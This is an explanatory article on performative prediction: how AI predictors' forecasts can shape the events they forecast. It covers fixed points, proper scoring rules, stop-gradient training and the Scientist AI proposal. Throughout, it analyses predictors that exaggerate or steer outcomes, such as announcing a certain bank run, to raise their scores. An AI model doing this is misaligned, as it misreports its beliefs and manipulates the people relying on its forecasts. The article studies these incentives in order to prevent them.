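# Self-fulfilling prophecies and performative prediction in AI predictive models

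## How a forecast can change the event it forecasts

A performative prediction influences the outcome it is about. The usual example is share prices. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, imagine an AI system that has learned from historical market data and news articles. Its users ask for the price of a stock one year ahead and trade on the answer. If the system forecasts a decline, they sell, which causes the decline. A forecast of a rise could instead have led them to buy, pushing the price up. Either forecast would have come true, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one the system should have given.

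The system in this example is a predictor, an AI system whose only output is forecasts, sometimes called an oracle. Predictors have long attracted safety researchers because a system that only answers questions seems to have little room to do harm. But *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a system perfectly sealed off from everything except its users still affects the world through its answers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of performative prediction in machine learning, says this happens whenever a model's prediction concerns people. That is a little too strong, since a forecast has no effect if nobody reads it, but influencing events is often the whole purpose of predicting them. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient will probably fall ill tries to prevent the illness, which would make the forecast false.

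### Reaction functions and fixed points

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) models the problem with a reaction function, f. If a predictor announces probability p for an event, f(p) is the event's true probability after the announcement. f(p) is constant if the announcement has no effect and varies with p if it does. The forecast is accurate only when f(p) = p. Such a forecast is a fixed point, or a self-fulfilling prophecy in the strict sense.

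Their example is a bank run. A newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the estimate when they decide whether to withdraw their money. Suppose that the chance of a run responds like this:

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so those three forecasts are fixed points. Any other forecast differs slightly from the probability it produces. Announcing 30% produces a true probability of 24.6%, and announcing 80% produces 82.1%. If the newspaper repeatedly printed the probability that its last figure had produced, any starting figure below 60% would drift towards 10% and any figure above 60% would drift towards 90%. A forecast of exactly 60% is accurate too, but these corrections would move any slightly different figure further from it.

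Even if the predictor has f exactly right, it can choose among three accurate forecasts. If it announces one of them, the bank will most likely survive, and if it announces another, the bank will most likely fail. No further fact about the bank's finances can determine which forecast to choose, because f already takes all such facts into account. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) makes the same point with a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, and several different answers would each be accurate once announced. The oracle's choice among them affects her future, but her question gives it no basis for choosing.

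A forecast p is accurate if f(p), the probability of the event given that forecast, equals p. At least one accurate forecast exists whenever f is continuous. For a yes-or-no event, f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, so the graph of f must meet the diagonal, where f(p) = p. For events with more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion. If changing the forecast always changes the probability by at most a fixed fraction (less than 1) of that change, there is only one accurate forecast.

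When there is only one fixed point, meaning one forecast that would come true if announced, the oracle has no choice between accurate forecasts, but its forecast still affects the outcome. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy model, a company's profit equals 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the profit the oracle forecasts. A company on course to earn 6 will earn 7.8 if the oracle announces 6. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, which is 75% more than the company would have earned without a forecast.

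If f jumps, it may have no fixed point. Suppose regulators step in exactly when the published risk reaches 50%, so that a run has a 90% chance if the published risk is below 50% and a 10% chance otherwise. Any number the newspaper prints will then be wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets round this by letting the forecaster randomise. By publishing forecasts and observing the outcomes, an algorithm can efficiently learn randomised forecasts that agree with outcomes on average, under a preset family of statistical checks, however abruptly people react. But Perdomo also proved that forecasts can pass every such check while explaining none of the variation in outcomes, in cases where other forecasts would have led to much smaller errors. Perdomo takes this as a reason not to judge forecasts only by how well they match events, since a forecaster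 can reduce its errors by steering events, which is a problem for AI safety.

Social scientists debated these questions long before anyone built a predictor. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can defeat itself. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, named the opposite case and illustrated it with a solvent bank that fails because of a rumour that it is insolvent. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in the same year, used Brouwer's theorem to prove that a correct public prediction can exist. But the forecaster has to know the reaction function, including how far the public will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) observes in *A reconsideration of the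 theory of social predictions*. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, added that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Armstrong and O'Rourke took up the problem for AI oracles in 2017. Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) describes a prediction machine and the people trying to work out whether it would produce self-fulfilling prophecies. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues named performative prediction and gave it a general theory in machine learning.

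Merton's sense of the term is narrower than the mathematical one because it requires the belief to be false at the start. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, relaxes this to "false or arbitrary", but adds that at least some of the people involved must misread the cause. For example, depositors think that their bank failed because it was insolvent, when it failed because they withdrew their money. A fixed point requires neither condition. A newspaper could print a 90% risk that a bank will fail, explain on the same page that the figure itself will cause most of that risk, and still be right. Merton's remark that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof still applies, because checking the forecasts against what happened will show the same good record whether the predictor foresaw the events or helped to cause them.

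### The 2023 argument about language models

Hubinger and colleagues consider what a pretrained language model, one trained only to predict text from a large body of writing, could do if it amounts to a predictor of the world. Their argument is theoretical and does not rest on observations of any deployed model. They compare the procedure that collects and filters the training text to a camera. The model learns to predict what the camera will show, and to do this well it has to represent much of the world behind the text. They also assume that the model is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as it can and does not use early outputs to make later predictions easier.

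A user who prompts this model with the start of an article dated next year is in effect asking about a world in which the article appears. People in that world probably consult predictive models, perhaps including this one, and act on the results. Predicting that world therefore involves predicting what those models will output.

Training does not determine how a model will handle the influence of its own forecasts. The training data are historical, so the model's forecasts never affected them, and training never rewarded the model for taking its influence into account. Training never penalised it for doing so either, because the data contain no case in which the model's forecast should have changed the world and did not. Rubi and Johannes describe three policies the model could therefore learn in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. It could forecast the world as it will actually unfold, with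 people reading the forecast, or as it would have unfolded had the model made no forecast. Or it might forecast a world in which some oracle makes a prediction, without identifying itself as that oracle. These policies give the same answers on historical data and differ only once people start to act on the model's forecasts.

It is hard to say in advance which policy a real model would learn. A model has no built-in reason to single out the system producing its output from everything else it represents. But its training text contains plenty of reasoning about how people will respond to forecasts, including forecasters' reasoning about their own forecasts, and the model could learn to reason this way too. A model that already has machinery for forecasting might also reuse it to represent a forecaster in the world, since training tends to favour simple solutions. Rubi and Johannes would prefer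 a predictor that never takes its own influence into account, a property they call consequence-blindness, but they doubt it will arise by default. Hubinger and colleagues think the model might also follow the chain of predictions about predictions for a few steps and then stop, or rely on a prior guess about what predictors tend to forecast. They think this isn't necessarily dangerous, but that nobody knows what forecasts it would lead to.

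A model that accounts for its own influence and selects forecasts for their expected accuracy can do harm even if it is myopic. A myopic predictor gains nothing from making next month's questions easier, but its present answer still affects the present outcome. In the bank example, a forecast of 60% leaves the outcome fairly close to a coin toss, so even an honest forecaster will often look wrong. After a forecast of 10% or 90%, the likelier outcome occurs nine times in ten. A predictor choosing among the three fixed points by expected accuracy therefore has a reason to avoid 60% and, if runs and non-runs are scored alike, no reason to prefer the bank's survival to its collapse. Hubinger and colleagues state the general point in terms of worlds that are stable and likely, where the announcement leaves little doubt about what will happen. The best-scoring forecast may also lie near a fixed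 point rather than exactly on one.

A forecast can also influence the outcome indirectly. Other AI systems may try to predict the model's output and act on their guess, which makes the outcome depend on the forecast even if no human reads it. Developers may also train a model on its own outputs, as in imitative amplification. In this scheme, people break a hard question into parts, have the model answer them, and then train the next version to imitate the combined result. If the process has several possible end points, the forecasts of early versions can determine which one later versions reach.

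One argument that this is dangerous is that a predictable world need not be a good one. Living humans, for example, are harder to predict than dead ones. A forecast would need enormous influence to cause anything like human extinction, and an ordinary stock forecast does not have it. The milder version of the worry requires only an audience that acts on the forecast and more than one possible outcome. In either case, the predictor would be selecting outcomes for their predictability, a standard that nobody chose for that purpose.

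People's reluctance to carry out a plan that the predictor expects to end in catastrophe is an unreliable filter against bad outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a fixed point only has to look good to the people who read the forecast to pass this filter. The filter would reward a search for futures that are predictable and sound appealing, and people are poor judges of complicated situations far in the future. Sometimes the filter fails even when everyone can see that the outcome is bad. Each shareholder who hears that the price will fall does better by selling, although all of them would prefer that it rose. Depositors who read that a bank run is likely are in the same position.

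Rubi and Johannes object to telling the predictor to pick the best of the accurate forecasts, because someone would then have to specify what "best" means for a system that acts on the world through its answers, which is the difficulty that predictors were supposed to avoid. Hubinger and colleagues go further and argue that a system rewarded for bringing about specified outcomes is in effect an agent, even if its actions are called forecasts. Heitzig concludes from the same difficulty that designers should take away the oracle's freedom to choose among the answers that would come true. On this view the oracle's influence can stay, because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by what they learn. Others would rather have the predictor answer the counterfactual question of what would happen if nobody read its forecast.

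## Why accuracy scores reward inaccurate and manipulative forecasts

A predictor that picks among several accurate forecasts is steering events. But if it maximises its expected accuracy score, it will usually announce an inaccurate one, because a slight exaggeration can make the outcome more predictable, which can raise the score more than the error lowers it. This incentive remains even when only one accurate forecast exists.

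### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a forecast a numerical score once the outcome is known. Under a proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Under a strictly proper rule, every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such rules encourage forecasters to be honest and careful in their assessments.

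The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. With its sign reversed, this is the usual training loss of language models, so a model trained to predict text is in effect maximising a logarithmic score. The quadratic rule, equivalent to the Brier score used for weather forecasts, is easier to calculate by hand. If p lists the reported probabilities of all the outcomes and q lists the true ones, the expected score is

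$$S(p,q) = 2\,p\cdot q - |p|^2 = |q|^2 - |p-q|^2$$

where p·q multiplies the two probabilities of each outcome and adds the products, and |p|² adds the squares of the reported probabilities.

The second form of the equation shows why the rule normally works. If the forecast cannot change q, the predictor controls only the error term, |p − q|², which is zero for an honest report. The other term, |q|², measures how predictable the event is. For a yes-or-no event, it is 1 if the outcome is certain and 0.5 if it is a coin toss. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits other scoring rules into the same two parts, the forecast's error and the outcome's unpredictability. The paper notes that McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring rules explicitly assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event. Without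 that assumption, a predictor can also raise its score by making q more extreme.

No strictly proper rule avoids this. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest report when the true probability is q. A theorem that *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to McCarthy and to Savage (1971) states, under mild conditions, that a rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph always curves upwards. For a yes-or-no event the rule then has the form

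$$S(p,q) = G(p) + g(p)\,(q-p)$$

where g is the slope of G. In a drawing, the predictor picks a point p on the curve, and its expected score is the height of the tangent line above q. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at p, so for a fixed q the best choice is p = q. A rule that paid the same for every honest forecast would give the predictor no reason to prefer one outcome to another, but its G would be flat, so it could not be strictly proper.

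*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues, 2022) analyses a predictor that can choose among several fixed points. For any fixed point, either all the higher ones or all the lower ones score better. If the scoring rule treats the two outcomes alike, the fixed point furthest from 50% scores best. An asymmetric rule may reward something other than predictability. With G(p) = p², for instance, a predictor gains by raising the probability of an event from 10% to 50%, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

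### Two worked examples

Suppose that an event has one accurate forecast, 70%, and that each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true probability by 0.3 points:

$$f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3\,(p - 0.7)$$

Under the quadratic rule, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.580. If the predictor reports 85% instead, the true probability rises to 74.5%. The greater predictability adds 0.040 to the score and the error subtracts 0.022, which leaves 0.598. For a report of 0.7 + x, the expected score is

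$$0.58 + 0.24x - 0.8x^2$$

Exaggerating by x brings a gain proportional to x and a loss proportional to x², so a small enough exaggeration always improves the score. The score is best at x = 0.15, which gives the report of 85%.

The logarithmic rule penalizes confident errors more heavily, but it does not remove the incentive to misreport. In the same world, the report that scores best under this rule is about 79.5%, while the resulting true probability is about 72.8%.

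Treutlein and colleagues compare the predictor to a trader in a betting market. A trader who holds many contracts that pay out if a candidate wins has a stake in that candidate's victory. If buying one more contract at too high a price makes the victory more likely, the trader may accept the small loss because the earlier contracts gain value. The market price then no longer reflects what the trader believes.

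For the bank run described earlier, the quadratic rule gives these expected scores:

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The honest forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run score equally well, but the predictor scores best by forecasting that a run is certain. Exaggerating upwards from 90% can raise the chance of a run to 94.6%, while exaggerating downwards from 10% barely lowers it. This difference in how depositors react leads the predictor to promote a run, regardless of whether the bank ought to survive.

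A predictor scored with the logarithmic rule would never announce a 100% chance of failure, because its score would be minus infinity if the bank survived. It would announce about 97%, and the true chance of failure would then be just under 94%.

### How general the problem is

A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score after accounting for its effect on the outcome. The term comes from machine learning, where researchers often treat the performative optimum as the goal. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the data distribution those models bring about. Oesterheld and colleagues instead ask whether the best-scoring forecast is honest.

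Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) had already shown that it generally is not for two simple kinds of influence. In the first, the true probability moves towards the forecast, as in the 70% example, and Chan's formula gives the same best report of 85%. In the second, a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. The predictor scores better by understating its confidence, because a cautious forecast leaves the outcome more predictable.

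Chan also considered fining forecasters who misreport. If a forecaster is paid by the Brier score and the expected fine equals the squared gap between the report and the truth, the forecaster's best report in the 70% example falls from 85% to about 74.3%. Larger fines bring it closer to 70%, but under Chan's assumptions no finite fine makes honesty exactly optimal unless the true probability is 50% or the outcome is certain. Honesty becomes optimal if the forecaster receives constant pay and is fined for misreporting. But the auditor would have to know the truth well enough to detect the misreport, and Chan says it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

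Oesterheld and colleagues allow any kind of influence and any number of outcomes. They proved that for every strictly proper rule there is a world with only one fixed point in which another forecast scores better than the fixed point. The proof starts from a world in which every forecast fulfils itself, so that f(p) = p. Every forecast is then accurate, and forecasts with a higher G score better. Now suppose that the true probability is always slightly closer than the forecast to some value p\*. Only p\* is still accurate, but if the shift is small enough, the scores hardly change and a more extreme forecast with a higher G still scores better.

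Such worlds are not rare exceptions. If an optimal forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the expected score must be level at that point, which means that

$$g'(p)\,(f(p)-p) + f'(p)\,g(p) = 0$$

If the forecast is also accurate, the first term is zero, so f′(p) or g(p) must be zero too. Either the forecast has no influence at that point, or G is flat there, as it is at 50% under the quadratic rule. When f is a smooth curve drawn at random from a sufficiently varied family, this coincidence has probability zero, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved the same for more than two outcomes. The theorem does not cover forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero, and it does not give the size of the error.

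### How large the error can be

Rearranging the same equation gives the size of the error for an optimal forecast between 0 and 1:

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{g(p)}{g'(p)}$$

The error equals the forecast's influence times the slope of G, divided by the curvature of G. If the optimal forecast is 0 or 1, this value is an upper limit on the size of the error. For more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues obtained a corresponding upper limit on the distance |p − f(p)|, again influence times slope over curvature. In the 70% example, the influence is 0.3, and at 85% the slope is 1.4 and the curvature is 4. The formula gives 0.3 × 1.4 / 4 = 0.105, which is the gap between 85% and 74.5%.

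If L is the forecast's maximum influence on the outcome, the error in a yes-or-no forecast is at most L/2 under the quadratic scoring rule and about 0.22L under the logarithmic rule. The choice of rule therefore matters, although both limits are worst cases.

A small error does not mean that the predictor has done little steering. When L is below 1, the distance between the optimal forecast and the single fixed point is at most the error divided by 1 − L. In the 70% example this is 0.105 / 0.7, or 15 percentage points. As L approaches 1, the limit becomes useless. Suppose that for any forecast below 80%, the true probability is

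$$f(p) = 0.8 - 0.97\,(0.8 - p)$$

and that it stays at 80% for higher forecasts. The only accurate forecast is 80%, with a quadratic score of 0.68. If the predictor announces that the event is impossible, its true probability falls to 2.4% and the expected score is 0.952. Anyone checking the record would find a predictor that was wrong by 2.4 points, although it had turned a likely event into a very unlikely one.

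### What another scoring rule can do

Since the error depends on the ratio of slope to curvature, a designer can try to choose a G for which that ratio is small everywhere. For yes-or-no events this is possible. If the slope is

$$g(p) = e^{Kp}$$

the curvature is K times as large as the slope, so the error is at most L/K. In the 70% example, K = 30 reduces the error to one percentage point, with a report of 71.4%.

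But the expected penalty for misreporting by a given amount is then proportional to e^(Kp), so it varies enormously with the true probability p. With K = 30, a one-point misreport is penalized about 148 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, and about 26 billion times as much at 90% as at 10%. A model trained this way might learn very little about the probabilities where errors are barely penalized, and a human forecaster would have cents at stake in one case and millions of dollars in another.

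Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect, and that the variation in stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For L = 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, their formula requires the stakes to vary only about sevenfold between probabilities of one quarter and three quarters, but for a permitted error of 0.001, the factor exceeds 10²⁰. A usable compromise may exist if an error of about one percentage point is tolerable.

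But even a perfectly accurate predictor would score better at some fixed points than at others. Under the exponential rule, the highest fixed point scores best, which in the bank run is 90%. If the rule swapped the roles of the two outcomes, 10% would score best. A designer who knows which outcome is better could choose the rule accordingly, but would then be rewarding the predictor for bringing that outcome about. Neither rule would give 60% the best score, because a convex G is never highest at a fixed point between two others.

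With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every world with a given amount of influence. The possible forecasts form a triangle or a higher-dimensional shape instead of a line, so the predictor can move its report along contours where G is constant. If people react to this move by changing the true distribution in the direction that increases G, the predictor's score rises by more than the misreport lowers it. Making G steeper does not help, because the gain grows too.

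When influence is weak, the unavoidable worst-case error is at least proportional to the strength of that influence. However, the construction in the proof forces an error of only about 0.013 times L, measured as the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two lists of probabilities. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect scoring rule but doesn't show that the best available one must perform badly.

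### What the simulations found

To see how large the errors might typically be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes and searched each for the forecast with the best quadratic score. In these worlds f was linear. For each outcome, they drew a random probability distribution, which became the true one if the predictor forecast that outcome with certainty. Any other forecast produced an average of the five distributions, weighted by the probabilities in the forecast. They stopped 52 searches that had not finished within two minutes, which left 948 worlds.

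The mean Euclidean distance between the optimal forecast and the true distribution was 0.100, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The median error was 0.076. The optimal forecast was further from the fixed point, at a mean distance of 0.152. Errors tended to be larger where the forecast had more influence, and this tendency was stronger where the fixed point was far from uniform across the five outcomes.

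These results show that substantial errors can occur without a specially constructed world, and that the general limit is often far too pessimistic, exceeding the actual error by 0.404 on average. But the averages depend on how the researchers sampled their worlds, and real audiences do not react to forecasts according to randomly drawn distributions. In most of these worlds, announcing an outcome as certain did not make it especially likely, whereas forecasting a bank run or a falling share price tends to make that outcome more likely. The forecasts also had a great deal of influence, because they alone determined which mixture of distributions came about.

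*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) emphasises that, in practice, seasons, policy changes and market forces also alter outcomes. These forces make little difference to the theory if the predictor has an accurate model of them, because it can average over them. In that case, f describes the remaining effect of its forecast, which may be small. Learning f from experience is harder, because the data keep changing for reasons unrelated to the forecasts.

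The simulated predictor did not have this difficulty because it had exact access to f, and it found the forecast with the highest expected score. A language model trained on historical text may never perform this calculation, even though its training loss is a proper scoring rule. But analyzing only one forecast about one event may understate the problem. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a predictor's influence could accumulate over many forecasts, each of which has little effect by itself.

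## Training a predictor without rewarding its influence

Changing how a predictor is trained might fully remove the reward for influence, which changing the scoring rule cannot do. The most ambitious goal is consequence-blindness, which Rubi and Johannes would like predictors to have. A consequence-blind predictor does not take its own influence into account. It treats the rest of the world as constant, so it has only one valid forecast and no incentive to manipulate anyone.

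Making a predictor ignore how readers react to its forecasts would not remove every incentive to influence outcomes. Other AI systems may guess what it will forecast and act on that guess. Models with similar training will also tend to give similar forecasts, so a predictor could treat its own output as evidence of what the others are forecasting, and choose a forecast that comes true if they all make it. Forecasts also affect which questions people ask next, and how many. A method that blocks one of these channels of influence may leave the others open.

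The researchers who made the 2023 argument about language models thought it unclear whether realistic training would favour such a complicated property, or what could make it more likely. One of their ideas was a model that uses causal decision theory, which judges a forecast only by what the forecast causes and so ignores what near-copies of the model do. Such a model would still count readers' reactions, because the forecast causes them. Rubi and Johannes therefore equate consequence-blindness with a "lonely" causal decision theory, which also ignores the forecast's effects on other agents. But controlling which decision theory a model learns seems extremely difficult, and a predictor may not have one at all.

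Blindness can also make forecasts less accurate. In the earlier example of the company's profit, a blind predictor would announce 6, and the announcement would raise the profit above 6.

### Holding the outcome fixed

A more modest goal is a predictor that may know about its influence but gains nothing by using it. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analyse a way to get one. A stop-gradient is an instruction in training that treats a quantity as fixed, so that the model is not adjusted to change it. Here the quantity is the probability that the forecast has produced:

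1. The predictor announces p. People react, and the event's true probability becomes q = f(p).
2. Training holds q fixed and changes the forecast to improve its expected score against q.
3. The predictor announces the new forecast, people react to that, and the cycle repeats.

A forecast is performatively stable if no alternative would score better against the outcome distribution that the forecast produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, where a forecast p equals the distribution f(p) it produces. This is because f(p) is the only report with the best expected score against f(p), so p is stable exactly when p = f(p).

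The left-hand side of the earlier equation for an optimal forecast is the derivative of the expected score. Its first part, g′(p)(f(p) − p), rewards accuracy, and its second part, f′(p)g(p), rewards influence. The stop-gradient removes the second part. In the earlier example, where 70% is the only accurate forecast, the accuracy part is zero at 70% under the quadratic rule, but the influence part is +0.24, so a predictor trained on the full derivative raises its forecast above 70%. It stops at 85%, where the two parts are −0.42 and +0.42 and cancel. With the stop-gradient, training moves a forecast of 85% back down to 70%.

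Ordinary training on observed outcomes has this stop-gradient built in. The predictor announces p, an outcome y occurs, and the training program differentiates the score S(p, y) with y as a recorded fact. Averaged over possible outcomes, this gives the left-hand side below, with the gradient inside the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(p)}\big[\nabla_p S(p,y)\big] \;\neq\; \nabla_p\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(p)}\big[S(p,y)\big]$$

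On the right, the program averages first and then differentiates, so the derivative also includes how a change in p would change the probability of each outcome. This version leads to the performatively optimal forecast, which scores best when its influence on the outcome is included.

In the bank run, moving all the way to the best reply each time gives the repeated corrections described earlier:

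| Round | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |

The first sequence ends at 10% and the second at 90%. Near a fixed point, repeated small corrections converge to it if the slope of f is below 1. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, but 1.225 at 60%, so training moves away from 60%.

The predictor becomes honest in both cases, and the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive. Treutlein and Hudson consider it an advantage that the predictor does not optimise its choice of fixed point for any goal. This is safer than steering towards predictability, but it does not protect depositors if training starts at 70%. They recommend such a predictor where there is a single safe fixed point, or where a fixed point chosen at random would probably be safe. They would still prefer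 a predictor that forecasts only what it cannot influence.

The procedure may also fail to converge. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Neither number is an accurate forecast, because a forecast of 90% leads to extra care and a forecast of 20% does not. Gradient descent would keep moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that maximised its expected score would forecast exactly 70%, the highest forecast at which the patient gets no extra care.

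Treutlein and Hudson also use a game to describe the difference between stability and optimality. One player, the forecaster, chooses p to score well against q, and the other chooses q to match f(p). If neither can move first, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the other player's reply, it chooses the performatively optimal forecast. The two players could be parts of a single model, with one part making forecasts and the other representing the world.

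No-regret learning leads to similar results. In this method, a forecaster tries to do nearly as well, on average, as the best alternative forecasts would have done, and regret is the amount by which it falls short. Oesterheld and colleagues score the alternatives on the outcomes that the forecaster's own announcements produced, so an alternative gets no credit for influence it might have had. Under mild conditions, average regret then goes to zero if and only if average forecasting error does, although the forecasts may keep switching between fixed points.

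In their model of a prediction market, the public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports, so traders with little weight have little reason to misreport. If equally weighted traders made the forecast in the 70% example, their reports would settle at about 70.9% with ten traders and 70.1% with a hundred, compared with 85% for a single predictor. The market's forecast can still influence events.

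### How the reward for influence returns

Hudson lists four ways predictors could learn to exploit their influence even though ordinary training does not differentiate through the world: the model may search for forecasts with a high expected score; something other than gradient descent, such as competition between companies, may select among models; a model trained on historical data may generalise badly to a world it can influence; or developers may build powerful models without gradient-based training.

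Some gradient-based methods also reward influence directly. In reinforcement learning with policy gradients, the model tries different answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This does not require knowing f, because the scores already include the effects of influence. In the 70% example, announcing 85% scores better on average than announcing 70%, so training reinforces the exaggeration. Treutlein and Hudson note the same problem with a system that learns to estimate the score of every possible announcement and then picks the one with the highest estimate.

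Learned search could have this effect even if the training program contains a stop-gradient. A stop-gradient changes how training adjusts the model, but it doesn't restrict what the trained model computes. If the model has learned to consider several forecasts, predict what would follow from each and choose the one with the best expected score, it will compute S(p, f(p)) itself.

Selection between models is harder to notice because each model's own training can look harmless. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, analysed this in population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including their parameters. This replacement step can select directly for parameters that change the data in the learner's favour, even if the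 learner's own training never rewards them. Hyperparameter search can do the same when it compares training methods by the scores they accumulate while their forecasts affect events.

Such selection needs many forecasts when the advantage is small. In the 70% example, the honest forecaster and the exaggerator would each need about 1,600 independent forecasts before the expected gap of 0.018 equalled one standard error. In the bank run, the gap between announcing 10% and announcing 100% is 0.072, and about 85 forecasts each would be enough. A company that keeps the model with the best live record could therefore select for influence unintentionally, most easily where influence is strong.

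The generalisation problem remains even if developers close all these routes. Training can correct manipulation a model has already learned, but removing the reward may do so slowly. In Hudson's toy experiments, training predictors in competition removed manipulation faster and more completely than removing the reward alone.

### Language models trained to forecast

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models as forecasters. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions. It was at least as accurate as OpenAI's o1, and its bets returned more than 10% in a trading simulation. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates training questions from daily news. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*,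 trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with a reward based on the Brier score. The model searched the web for evidence published before each question's cutoff. Its error was slightly lower than that of Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 against 0.256), at about 5% of the cost.

On a resolved question, the forecast cannot change the outcome, so f is constant and the reward depends only on accuracy. Some training is closer to live forecasting. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), for example, used reinforcement-learning questions that were written before training and resolved afterwards. But even on an open question, a forecast made in training has no influence if nobody sees or acts on it.

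These papers did not test what would happen if such forecasts became influential, so what follows is inferred from the theory. If a developer kept training a model on live questions and published its answers, the policy-gradient problem could appear, depending on the details of the training. Afifi and colleagues used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that, in the 70% example, the model answers both 70% and 85%, and the developer publishes only the 85%. The true probability becomes 74.5%. Scored against that shared outcome, the published answer earns 0.598 and the unpublished one earns 0.616, so training favours the honest answer. If each answer instead went to a separate audience and produced its own outcome, the exaggerated answer would earn 0.598 and the honest one 0.580, so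 training would favour the exaggeration.

There is little evidence so far that AI forecasts have made expert human forecasters more likely to share the models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the biases of language models with those of forecasters on the website Metaculus. The correlation was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards. Widespread copying should have kept it high. The forecasters may have learned to correct for the models' biases, which would also be a kind of influence. The paper also reports that different AI forecasters make correlated errors, which makes the near-copy channel more plausible.

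Language models can also influence their own later training. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) considers systems that help generate and select the text they will learn from. It treats performative stability as a sensible target because retraining a stable model leaves it unchanged. But a system can be stable at an outcome people would not have chosen, as in the bank run.

### Consequence-invariant training

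*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes Scientist AI, a design meant to remove the reward for influence from the whole training process. Its method, consequence-invariant training, never rewards, penalises or selects the model based on the effects of its deployed forecasts. This rule covers both the updates within a training run and the choice between saved versions of the model, so it would forbid choosing a version because it had the best record in deployment. The design is a set of requirements and arguments rather than a finished system.

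The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a prior and those data. If people later observe the effects of its forecasts, developers may add the observations to a larger dataset for a future training run, but they must not feed them back into the current one. Feedback loops can still form between successive models. If each new model learned from events that the last one had influenced, the sequence could resemble the repeated corrections in the bank run.

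The predictor can still reason about its own influence. It treats a published forecast as an intervention, an action imposed on the world from outside, and estimates what would follow. A forecast q is consistent if the predictor would still give q after taking its publication into account:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

Q is the predictor's estimate for event y in context x, and the "do" term represents publishing q. This is the condition f(p) = p, with the predictor's own estimate in place of the true reaction function.

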